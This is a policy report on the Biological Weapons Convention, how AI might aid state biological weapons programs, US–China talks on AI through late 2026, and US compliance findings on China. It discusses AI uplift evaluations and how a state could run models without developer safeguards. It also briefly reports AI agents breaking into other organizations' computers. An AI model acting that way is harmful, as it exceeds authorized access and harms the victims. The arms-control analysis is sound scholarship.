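# Joint US–China Statements on AI and State Biological Weapons Programs

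## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and where AI comes in

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons, and it already binds both the United States and China. Some proposals call for the two governments to jointly promise not to use artificial intelligence (AI) in a biological weapons program. What such a promise could add to the existing ban depends on what the ban covers and on what AI would change for a government that meant to break it.

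The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It followed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to build and store them. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' treaty page, *Biological Weapons Convention*, the BWC was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 members, and four more states have signed but not ratified it.

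The convention's text came out of Cold War bargaining. In August 1971, the United States submitted one draft, and the Soviet Union and six associated states submitted an identical one, according to Tuzmukhamedov (2021) in *Convention on the Prohibition of ... Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons*, a legal commentary for the United Nations. The United States gave up its own offensive program in 1969 and destroyed the agents between 1971 and 1973, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that the United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature and ratified it on 26 March 1975. China joined on 15 November 1984 by accession, the route for a state that did not sign the treaty earlier.

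### Article I and the general purpose criterion

Article I contains the central promise, which is that members will never develop, make, store or obtain biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile ends.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether an agent is lawful depends on its purpose, type and quantity, not on a list of banned germs. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. For example, a public laboratory may keep a few vials of the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not grow far more than vaccine work could use. An army that loads any amount of the bacterium into a warhead breaks the treaty.

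The promise includes the words "never in any circumstances", which Tuzmukhamedov takes to mean that a member may not build biological weapons even if a rival has built them. Article I does not explicitly ban use, but several Review Conferences have affirmed that hostile use violates it. Members hold these conferences about every five years to assess the treaty and agree on how to read it.

The treaty's ban depends on purpose, but the text leaves "peaceful purposes" largely undefined. It permits biodefense, meaning government work to detect, prevent or treat a biological attack. This includes developing vaccines, antidotes and protective gear, which can require handling the same agents an attacker would choose. An outsider can therefore see inside a laboratory and still not know what the work is intended for. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) calls the difficulty of proving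 intent the treaty's critical weakness and adds that a broad definition encourages disputes over what the treaty covers. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands took the position that the treaty does not cover insects.

The same broad wording brings AI within the treaty, although the text never mentions computers. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". UNODA's *Science and Technology* explains that the Eighth Review Conference in 2016 read those words to include agents that people create or alter artificially, as well as natural ones. The conference also read the article as applying to developments in the life sciences and "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention". On that reading, it makes no difference whether a scientist or software proposed the design. Bijl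 and colleagues say directly that AI-designed pathogens fall under the ban if their purpose is hostile.

A government that used AI to develop a biological weapon would already be in breach of the convention, which bans developing such weapons. How the convention applies to the software itself is less clear. A trained model on a server is not an agent or a toxin, and calling it "equipment" in the sense of Article I stretches the term. The convention covers a model mainly through the purpose of the work it is part of, so cases are hard to judge when defensive and offensive research would run the same calculations.

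### The other duties

Article II obliges members to destroy any biological weapons they have or divert them to peaceful use. Russia's compliance remained in dispute after the Cold War. In January 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a large offensive program through the 1970s and 1980s, violating the treaty it had helped to write. The Arms Control Association cites a 2017 US finding that Russia's reports since 1992 had not satisfactorily shown whether it destroyed what remained of the program or diverted it to peaceful use.

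Article III forbids members from transferring these weapons to anyone, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing another state to acquire them. Because the ban covers assistance, it clearly applies to expert advice, and it should also apply when software provides that advice. Lawyers once debated whether the article also covered help to private groups. The UN Security Council addressed such help separately in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to withhold support from non-state actors seeking these weapons.

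Article IV requires each member to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A government must therefore refrain from these activities itself and also stop others within its reach from carrying them out, including private laboratories and technology companies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, cites a 2001 amendment to the criminal law and a biosecurity law in force since April 2021 as China's measures. The treaty does not specify what such laws must contain, so members can meet the duty in very different ways.

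Two articles of the convention cover suspected violations. Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arises, either directly or through UN procedures. If that fails, Article VI lets a member take a complaint, with its evidence, to the Security Council, which may then open an investigation that all members must cooperate with. The United States and China each hold a veto on the Council, so Article VI is poorly suited to a complaint by either against the other. Russia has invoked both articles against the United States, without result.

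Under Article X, members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and have a right to take part in it. Tuzmukhamedov compares this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which also couples a ban with access to civilian technology. The pairing matters for AI because biological software is dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and hostile purposes. A state seeking such software can therefore cite Article X, even if another state withholds it by citing the Article III duty not to assist a weapons program.

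According to UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Article XII requires Review Conferences to take account of new scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty. Members can therefore put AI on the agenda without amending the treaty.

### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has no inspectorate. Nuclear safeguards rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chemical weapons ban has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors into member states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares these regimes and finds that the biological treaty relies on members' commitments and on information they volunteer, with no central body to check either. The BWC's small Implementation Support Unit does administrative work. Negotiations on a legally binding verification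 protocol collapsed in 2001.

Members file yearly reports on their biological activities, called confidence-building measures, instead of undergoing inspections. The Second Review Conference agreed to the reports in 1986, and the system began in 1987. According to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, they aim to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Members should submit six forms by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year. One form covers research centers and national biodefense programs, and another covers past offensive and defensive work. The rest cover unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, national legislation and vaccine plants.

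A rival can compare these reports with what it knows from elsewhere and ask about the gaps. This is useful but limited, since nobody audits the forms and each government may restrict its report to other members. *BWC confidence building measures*, an article on the system, describes a cover page on which a state can simply mark "Nothing to declare". It also says that no more than half of the members took part in any year until 2021. In August 2025, CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, observed that participation had been climbing for about a decade. China says that it has filed every year since 1989.

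The Soviet case shows how little self-reporting can catch. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program even though it was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official papers. Wasil and colleagues note that the treaty's own procedures did not detect the program and that defectors exposed it.

### What AI could add to a government's program

The public argument about AI and biological weapons is mostly about people who could not make such weapons today. Researchers call the extra capability a tool gives its user "uplift". For a novice, this would be basic knowledge of what to do, in what order, and how to recover when an experiment fails. Bijl and colleagues have this kind of uplift in mind when they warn that AI-generated laboratory protocols could help non-state actors.

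A state program is weapons work that a government runs, pays for or knowingly shelters. The government already employs trained microbiologists, owns secure laboratories and can buy equipment under the cover of medicine or defense. States built such programs long before modern AI. The Arms Control Association lists ten diseases whose agents the Soviet program weaponized, including smallpox and plague. A chatbot that explains laboratory technique would add little to such a program.

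AI would more plausibly help a government with speed, design and concealment. Software that reads the literature, analyzes results and plans the next experiment speeds up research, and Bijl and colleagues mention automated laboratories that could scale up dangerous experiments. Models can also propose or compare biological candidates before anyone tests them, including ones not found in nature. Vaccine and drug developers want these tools for the same design work.

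AI could also help states hide weapons programs, an effect that gets less attention but may matter most for a treaty without inspectors. If AI let thirty scientists do what once took three hundred, fewer people could defect, and defectors exposed the Soviet program. Satellites also cannot photograph work done on computers. However, a military stockpile still requires production, storage and a means of delivery, all of which involve physical work.

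A government also depends less on AI companies than a novice does. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and can close the accounts of people who persist. A capable state can run a model on its own machines, or train one, without these restrictions, so safeguards that work well against a novice may do almost nothing to stop it.

All of this is inference from how past programs worked and from what AI does in ordinary biology. Direct evidence is thin, and the best experiment so far concerns novices. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 participants with little laboratory experience attempted practical biology tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. On the main measure, fixed in advance, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. In groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people and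 five. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it is evidence against the claim that the models of the time turned beginners into competent virologists.

The trial has almost no bearing on state programs. It measured whether AI could stand in for training that government scientists already have. Those scientists might gain nothing from that kind of help but a good deal from help that a beginner could not use. The tasks did not test the design of new agents, or whether AI could let a team work faster or with fewer people. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

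A later finding by a developer is more relevant to governments. In "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it concluded that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgments can be true because a model may save a skilled team a great deal of effort without helping enough with new weapons to reach the threshold.

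The finding deserves some weight because it concerns people with money and expertise, whom the novice trial left out. However, the company assessed its own product against a threshold it wrote itself. "Well-resourced" could describe a well-funded private group as easily as a ministry of defense, and a government with decades of experience in the field may have less to gain than either.

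## What has been proposed and what the two governments have said

If AI helps well-equipped teams more than beginners, governments' own weapons programs deserve at least as much attention as terrorists do. Most published proposals for US–China cooperation focus instead on keeping dangerous AI models away from private groups, and very few include promises by the two governments about their own conduct. A separate idea is for both governments to raise AI at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Commentators often treat these ideas as one, but an agreement about terrorists would not cover state programs, and a debate among the treaty's members would not by itself commit either government to anything.

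### Renouncing AI in state weapons programs

The clearest wording for a mutual renunciation comes from James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a research institute in Washington. He wrote an essay shortly after American researchers first used AI to design new viruses. Although those viruses attack bacteria, the result led to calls for international agreements, and Lewis considered what form one could take. One option he describes is "a general commitment at the political level" not to conduct research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States would all have to support it, which he considers unlikely.

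Lewis's option is a declaratory pledge, a government's public promise about its own conduct with no inspection or penalty attached. It includes Russia as well as the United States and China. There is good reason to include Russia, given the Soviet program and the continuing dispute over what became of it, but a third signatory also makes the pledge harder to obtain.

Lewis's other option is for governments to agree on performance thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime does this for missiles, with supplier states restricting exports based on payload and range. Lewis thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. A general pledge avoids that problem, but it leaves governments to decide for themselves what it covers.

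### Keeping capable models from non-state actors

Proposals about terrorists and other private groups are more common. An early one, The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024), appeared shortly before the first official talks. It proposes that the two governments begin with AI tools that could help terrorists build biological or chemical weapons. It argues that talks on nuclear weapons might be difficult, but that both countries want to keep these tools from terrorists and have publicly opposed biological and chemical weapons. The essay considers chatbots a smaller danger than biological design tools, specialized models that propose molecules such as proteins. It reports that many non-proliferation experts want regulation to focus on the point where a digital design becomes physical material.

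Other proposals are narrower. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, published a proposal for common norms on open-source biology models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued for nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check customers' orders and identities. The same year, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and a Chinese partner organization named misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority.

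These proposals are diplomatically easier because neither government has to discuss its own laboratories. They would also help both governments carry out their existing duty under Article IV of the BWC. But the two governments would be enforcing limits on others and not on themselves, so a defense ministry with its own model would face no new limits on using it.

### Raising AI at the BWC

Much less published work supports a joint US–China initiative at the BWC, although parts of the idea exist separately. Trump proposed an AI verification system for the convention in 2025, but as an American initiative. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, but its officials say this about AI in general. Lewis argues that amending existing non-proliferation agreements is the best way to deal with AI-enhanced weapons for now, and he says the BWC may need supplementing. He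 does not suggest that Washington and Beijing act together at the BWC.

ChinaTalk's article on DNA screening advises against using the BWC. It warns that a treaty process would bring in old disputes about verification, sovereignty, cheating and who may inspect whom, and that China is reluctant to report sensitive biosecurity problems to international bodies. This objection is sensible for DNA screening, which companies can carry out without settling those disputes. It is weaker for a renunciation of weapons work, because accusations of cheating are part of that subject wherever the governments discuss it.

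### From the Geneva talks to the Beijing summit

The governments themselves have moved slowly. In 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration at an international summit on AI safety. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a review of joint statements, reproduces the declaration's warning about "potential intentional misuse" of the most advanced systems. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI.

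Those experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American account is *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). Watson called the discussion candid and constructive, and said each side had described its approach to AI safety. The Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The statement does not mention biological weapons.

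Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, later wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts who outlined shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. McGuire knew the talks well but was not a neutral observer. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also report, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the talks drifted into politics and trade.

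Watson's list of Chinese participants, however, includes the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the internet regulator, alongside the foreign ministry and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. China's delegation therefore included agencies outside the diplomatic service, but the list does not show whether they sent people with technical knowledge.

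Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office. The subject came up again when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

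On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In the remarks The Standard quotes, he spoke about AI serving human civilization and did not repeat Bessent's point about non-state actors. Bessent was talking about access to powerful models in general and did not mention biology. His protocol would leave governments free to use the models they already control.

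### Summits and statements from September to November 2026

On 15 September, after the Chinese foreign ministry's regular briefing, Bloomberg asked how China assesses risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. Guo replied that China takes AI's risks very seriously and works to prevent abuse and malicious use, and he pointed to an updated AI safety framework that Chinese agencies had released the day before. He did not mention biological weapons in his answer, which appears in Beijing Daily's *中方如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026).

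Spokespeople often answer specific questions in general terms, so the omission is weak evidence about Chinese policy. Guo also said that a few countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, and that China supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance. If that is a firm position, Beijing might prefer a discussion at the BWC to a promise made only with Washington.

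In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected international efforts to establish control over AI, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). But he was already pursuing the subject bilaterally with China. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described constructive exchanges on AI during trade consultations just before Xi came to Washington.

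At the Washington summit of 24–25 September, the two governments turned those exchanges into a formal dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The next meeting was due by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but did not make clear what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other.

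China's foreign ministry published a similar account that referred to AI rather than "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That article lists bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, but the passages it quotes from the two governments do not. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the incident channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body supporting it. Such a channel could carry an urgent message about a biological incident, but nobody on it would be qualified to judge the science.

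Foreign Minister Wang Yi went somewhat further on 23 October, saying that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The remark suggests that Beijing sees bilateral talks and global rules as compatible. A joint US–China statement that both governments then took to the BWC would combine the two, although Wang did not propose one.

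In a speech on 10 November, Bessent listed three subjects for the dialogue: how to evaluate advanced models before release, how to preserve human control, and how to report serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. His plans covered model testing, which could include tests for biological misuse, but again did not cover the conduct of weapons programs.

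Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

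On the same day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology during his visit to Shenzhen.

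The US and Chinese leaders published one text in Shenzhen, with Russian President Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international criminal courts and nuclear weapons. The three presidents reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The text contains nothing on AI or biological weapons.

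The dialogue session due by November came after the leaders' meeting. On 21 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. At that point, the autumn's diplomacy had produced the dialogue, the incident channel and the leaders' remarks in Shenzhen.

No known joint US–China statement on AI from 2024 to 2026 mentions biological weapons. The closest is a plan for a protocol on non-state actors, described by one official, Bessent. Neither government has publicly offered to renounce the use of AI in any biological weapons program of its own, and each would first have to decide how to do so without appearing to admit that it has one.

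### A shared sense of danger

Analysts disagree about whether the two governments could go further. Lewis sets three conditions for an agreement: the parties must perceive the same danger, agree that it needs action, and limit the number of participants. He wrote before the 2026 summits and found the conditions unmet.

His model for a shared sense of danger is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. McGuire uses the same example, noting that the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of the crisis, after years without results. China's leaders never went through a similar crisis with Washington, and he thinks this makes them less inclined to treat arms control as a common interest.

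Events in 2026 have caused some of the alarm that was previously missing. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. AI agents later broke into other organizations' computers. These cybersecurity events gave both governments a reason to set up an incident channel, but much less reason to discuss biology.

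The shared danger of biological terrorism is easy to accept. Even McGuire grants that a non-state actor who used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten both countries with catastrophe, and that addressing this threat will eventually require cooperation. A renunciation is different because each government would fear the other, so agreeing that terrorists are dangerous does not mean agreeing about state laboratories.

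### Good faith and verification

McGuire's main argument is that Beijing cares most about catching up with American AI, which he puts eight months ahead, and treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He thinks Beijing would see any limit on Chinese capabilities as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He concludes that China is unlikely to accept real constraints or to respect any it did accept.

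This argument is strongest against limits on chips or on training powerful models. A promise not to use AI for biological weapons would restrict neither, so a Chinese government intent on catching up could sign it while giving up almost nothing. McGuire's account of Beijing's motives gives little reason to expect a refusal and more reason to doubt that a signature would mean much.

The way the two governments organize the talks gives his suspicion some support. Bessent and He, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, also chaired the September dialogue on AI, so either side can easily tie progress on safety to chips or tariffs. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the safety talks.

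McGuire also says that any agreement would be "impossible to verify" and that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. The first claim would hold even if China had an excellent record, because outsiders would still be unable to confirm its compliance. His essay gives no examples to support the second.

Lewis agrees that verification is a serious obstacle, and attributes this to biological equipment having both civilian and military uses. Restrictions on breweries were considered in earlier efforts to control these weapons. Lewis also recalls the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to reveal weapons production. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American accusation concerned an ingredient of a nerve agent. The case still shows that a government can badly misjudge a factory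 from a distance.

A closer precedent is the two governments' 2015 promise, later broken, not to steal trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that the deal was short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A biological pledge would have the same weakness, because the BWC's ban depends on purpose, and adding AI to it would not make a laboratory's purpose any easier to see.

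McGuire proposes widening the American lead in AI. He argues that tighter export controls could put the United States eighteen to twenty-four months ahead, and that China would then accept modest limits and fear that superior American models would detect any cheating. This seems unlikely to work for biology. A lead in AI would not give American officials access to Chinese laboratories, and a larger lead could make Beijing more worried about what American laboratories might do with it.

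He also argues that nuclear weapons are probably the only case in which both countries would give up the military advantages of AI. The unwritten Shenzhen agreement on human involvement does not refute this, since a commander who must approve an attack can still use AI to plan it. Biological weapons are a better counterexample. Both states renounced them when they joined the BWC, so officially neither has an advantage left to give up, and the remaining question is whether each believes the other.

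### The number of participants

Lewis thinks every additional country makes agreement harder, and he rejects the UN as a starting point because its membership is too diffuse. He also recommends amending existing treaties, but the BWC has almost as many members as the UN. These recommendations are compatible only if a few governments agree on the substance first and then bring it to the other members.

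When he wrote, Lewis thought a commitment from the American, Chinese and Russian presidents was unlikely because Beijing and Moscow were preoccupied and the Trump administration preferred to discuss trade. The Shenzhen declaration weakens part of that explanation, because the three presidents met, discussed international security and signed a text. The text was about nuclear weapons rather than Lewis's pledge.

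### Technical exchange instead of negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks, including the risk that a model makes biological weapons easier to create or use. They don't think the dialogue should aim for any agreement, and the two sides would not trade concessions. They also think it is too early for the "red lines" that the industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested on biosecurity and other subjects.

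MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire less than they suggest. They say he wants the dialogue to produce limits on both countries' AI, but he writes that Trump's aim in Beijing should not be an agreement, and he too favors a narrow dialogue on safety. The main difference is that he thinks talks will achieve little without economic pressure, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander expect the talks themselves to build trust.

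Their approach appears to exclude a renunciation, because they say the parties should not aim even for shared norms. But they leave room for understandings that emerge from the talks, and they suggest the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model. In their reading, each president had already concluded for his own reasons, not because of a promise from the other, that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. A statement on biological weapons could work the same way, since both governments already say they have no such weapons and want none.

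ChinaTalk's article on DNA screening makes a related distinction between "contingent" and "demonstrated" cooperation. In contingent cooperation, each side acts only if the other does, so secret cheating leaves the honest party worse off. In demonstrated cooperation, each side takes steps it wants to take anyway and shows evidence of them. DNA screening suits the second approach because a government can report how many companies screen their orders. A renunciation is harder to classify because a government that sees no use for biological weapons would keep its promise whatever its rival did, but could not easily show that it has no program.

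### What a small survey of experts found

Before the Washington summit, Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. He also surveyed six people involved in Track II dialogues on AI safety, which are talks between experts who do not represent their governments. Both groups gave each of twelve possible topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on it and one for its importance in reducing serious risks. He drew some of the topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a study of more than 40 policy and corporate documents.

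Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed on whether it could work. Among the former officials, the only two topics that scored above 50% for feasibility were nuclear risk and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

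- the risk that current or near-future models could enable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussions on nuclear risk.

The biological topics did well in this combined ranking even though the people with experience of official talks rated none of them above 50% for feasibility. Kimmel still recommends starting with the first three topics, because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. He would begin with a working group that shares information at low cost and later moves to closer cooperation.

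Thirteen people are too few to make the exact ranking very reliable. Kimmel found them through his own contacts and referrals, and everyone in the group with government experience was American, so the survey does not directly measure what Chinese officials would accept. It is more useful for showing how former negotiators differ from AI safety specialists. It also leaves the main question open, because none of the four leading topics would require either government to renounce anything in its own weapons work.

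## American findings on China's compliance

The United States has questioned China's compliance with the BWC in public reports since 1993. An American president who made a joint promise about AI with China would be making it with a government that US officials suspect of hiding an old biological weapons program. They also suspect China's military medical institutions of toxin research that may violate the treaty. These suspicions concern different periods and different articles of the convention, and press accounts often present them as more certain than the official reports do.

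### How the State Department grades compliance

American law requires the president to report each year on whether countries, including the United States, keep their arms control commitments. The State Department's 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, came out that April and mainly covers events in 2024. The department does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

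The State Department writes the compliance report, but intelligence agencies supply the underlying facts. The Director of National Intelligence must concur, and the department consults the Defense and Energy Departments and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

In the report, a "violation" means that the United States has determined that a state acted contrary to a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means that the government has reason to believe a state may have broken its obligation, but doubts about the facts or the law prevent a determination. The department uses neither term for China's old program, saying instead that it lacks "sufficient information" to determine whether China met its obligation.

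The report also excludes findings that concern only what a state might do in the future. The department defines a state biological warfare program as "a leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, produce or keep agents for possible use as weapons. Under that definition, troubling research in a military laboratory would not count as a program unless the country's leaders had approved it as weapons work.

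### How the wording on China changed

The department has recorded "questions and concerns" about China's compliance since the 1993 edition. The 2005 edition went further and judged that China kept some elements of an offensive capability in violation of the treaty. More recent editions use the weaker language of concern.

Coverage has also varied between editions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organization, Russia was the only country with a biological weapons profile in the 2018 edition, and the report added the other profiles in 2019. A missing entry in an earlier year is therefore poor evidence that the US government had stopped worrying about China.

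Since 2020, much of the argument has been about single words. In the 2021 edition, the department stated that China had "engaged in activities with dual-use applications", a passage reproduced in a bill before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2021). A year earlier, it had called the applications "potential". The Washington Times (2021) attributed the change to new intelligence and suggested that the source might be a Chinese military doctor who had defected to Europe.

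One missing word is weak evidence for that inference. Dual-use work can by definition serve peaceful or hostile ends, so dropping "potential" barely strengthens the accusation. The same edition still expressed concern about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions because of its "potential as a biological threat".

The State Department changed its description of China's past program in the 2022 edition. A year earlier, it had written that China "had probably weaponized" several agents. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the department had replaced "probably". The newspaper also quoted a passage that placed the former production at two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao. In the next edition, the State Department (2023) wrote that China had "reportedly" weaponized the agents. With "reportedly", the department attributed the claim to someone else's account instead of giving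 its own estimate of its likelihood, as it had with "probably".

The 2023 edition also described current Chinese work as having "potential BW applications" (BW means biological weapons). This wording restored the word "potential", but the applications were now weapons. The State Department (2024) then added a specific suspicion, "possible development of toxins for military purposes", and singled out research on marine toxins, the poisons that some sea creatures make.

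The department softened its finding in 2025. It changed "continued to engage" to "previously engaged" in describing China's part in the activities, and it replaced "possible development" of toxins with "research of toxins for potential military purposes". The second change has some legal significance because Article I does not list research among the banned acts.

The 2025 text does not clear China. Further down, the department says that Chinese military medical institutions carried out toxin and biotechnology "research and development" in 2024, and that this raises concern under Article I. The word "previously" therefore probably refers to the year under review and does not mean that the work had stopped.

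### The program China never declared

The older charge is that China ran an offensive biological weapons program from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s and never accounted for it. The State Department says China reportedly made weapons from the toxins ricin and botulinum and from the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia.

This charge involves both a political commitment and a legal duty. BWC members have made a political commitment to report past offensive programs in their yearly confidence-building measures, but China's reports have never disclosed a program or identified the two sites. Article II legally requires members to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful use. The department has seen no information showing that China did either, and says it cannot determine whether China met this requirement.

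Inconsistent dates in the 2025 edition make the public case harder to judge. According to that edition, historical information suggests that production took place before China signed the BWC in 1972. But China did not sign that year and joined only in 1984, as the same passage correctly states. The convention did not bind China until then, so making such weapons earlier would not have breached it.

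By the department's dates, the program continued for several years after China joined the treaty in 1984, which would have broken Article I. The Washington Times reported in 2022 that the last working production plant, at Lingbao, stopped operating in 1987, in which case China may have been running a weapons plant while a member of the treaty. If production instead ended before 1972, there may have been much less left to destroy by 1984. The public text does not establish which account is right, and the department's formal finding addresses only whether China later eliminated the program.

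### Toxin research at military institutions

The newer charge concerns current research by Chinese military scientists. In 2023 the department described work at military medical institutions to "identify, test, and characterize diverse families of potent toxins." China's yearly reports left out this work and related research on pathogens.

Under the general purpose criterion, whether toxin research is allowed depends on its purpose. An army has good reasons to study poisons that an enemy might use against its troops, and food inspectors and drug developers also study marine toxins. Identifying and testing a toxin is consistent with all of these purposes. Large quantities without a medical use, or work on a way to deliver the toxin, would be much stronger evidence of a weapon, but the unclassified text reports neither.

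The department's own definition of a weapons program is a useful test here. It lists four kinds of activity that such a program would probably include:

- research, development or testing of agents or dispersal devices for use as weapons
- facilities that produce agents or are meant to
- training, doctrine or plans for using them
- actual or attempted use.

The public charge against present-day China covers only the first of these, and even there the department calls the weapons applications "potential". It does not claim that China's leaders have approved a weapons effort.

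China's omission of the research from its yearly reports is more telling than the research itself, because the reports are meant to make military biology more open. But the omission is weak evidence of a weapons program. A government might leave out defensive research to hide what its army knows or fears, or because it reads the forms' requirements narrowly.

### What the 2025 edition claims about AI

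The 2025 edition mentions AI in only one sentence of its assessment of China, stating that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI and machine learning tools to advance efforts related to biological weapons applications. In the preceding sentence, the report judges that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. The 2023 and 2024 assessments of China did not mention AI.

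The State Department judged that China could probably use AI tools in this way, but gave no example of a Chinese laboratory doing so. The Washington Times (2025) overstated this finding when it attributed to the department the claim that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort".

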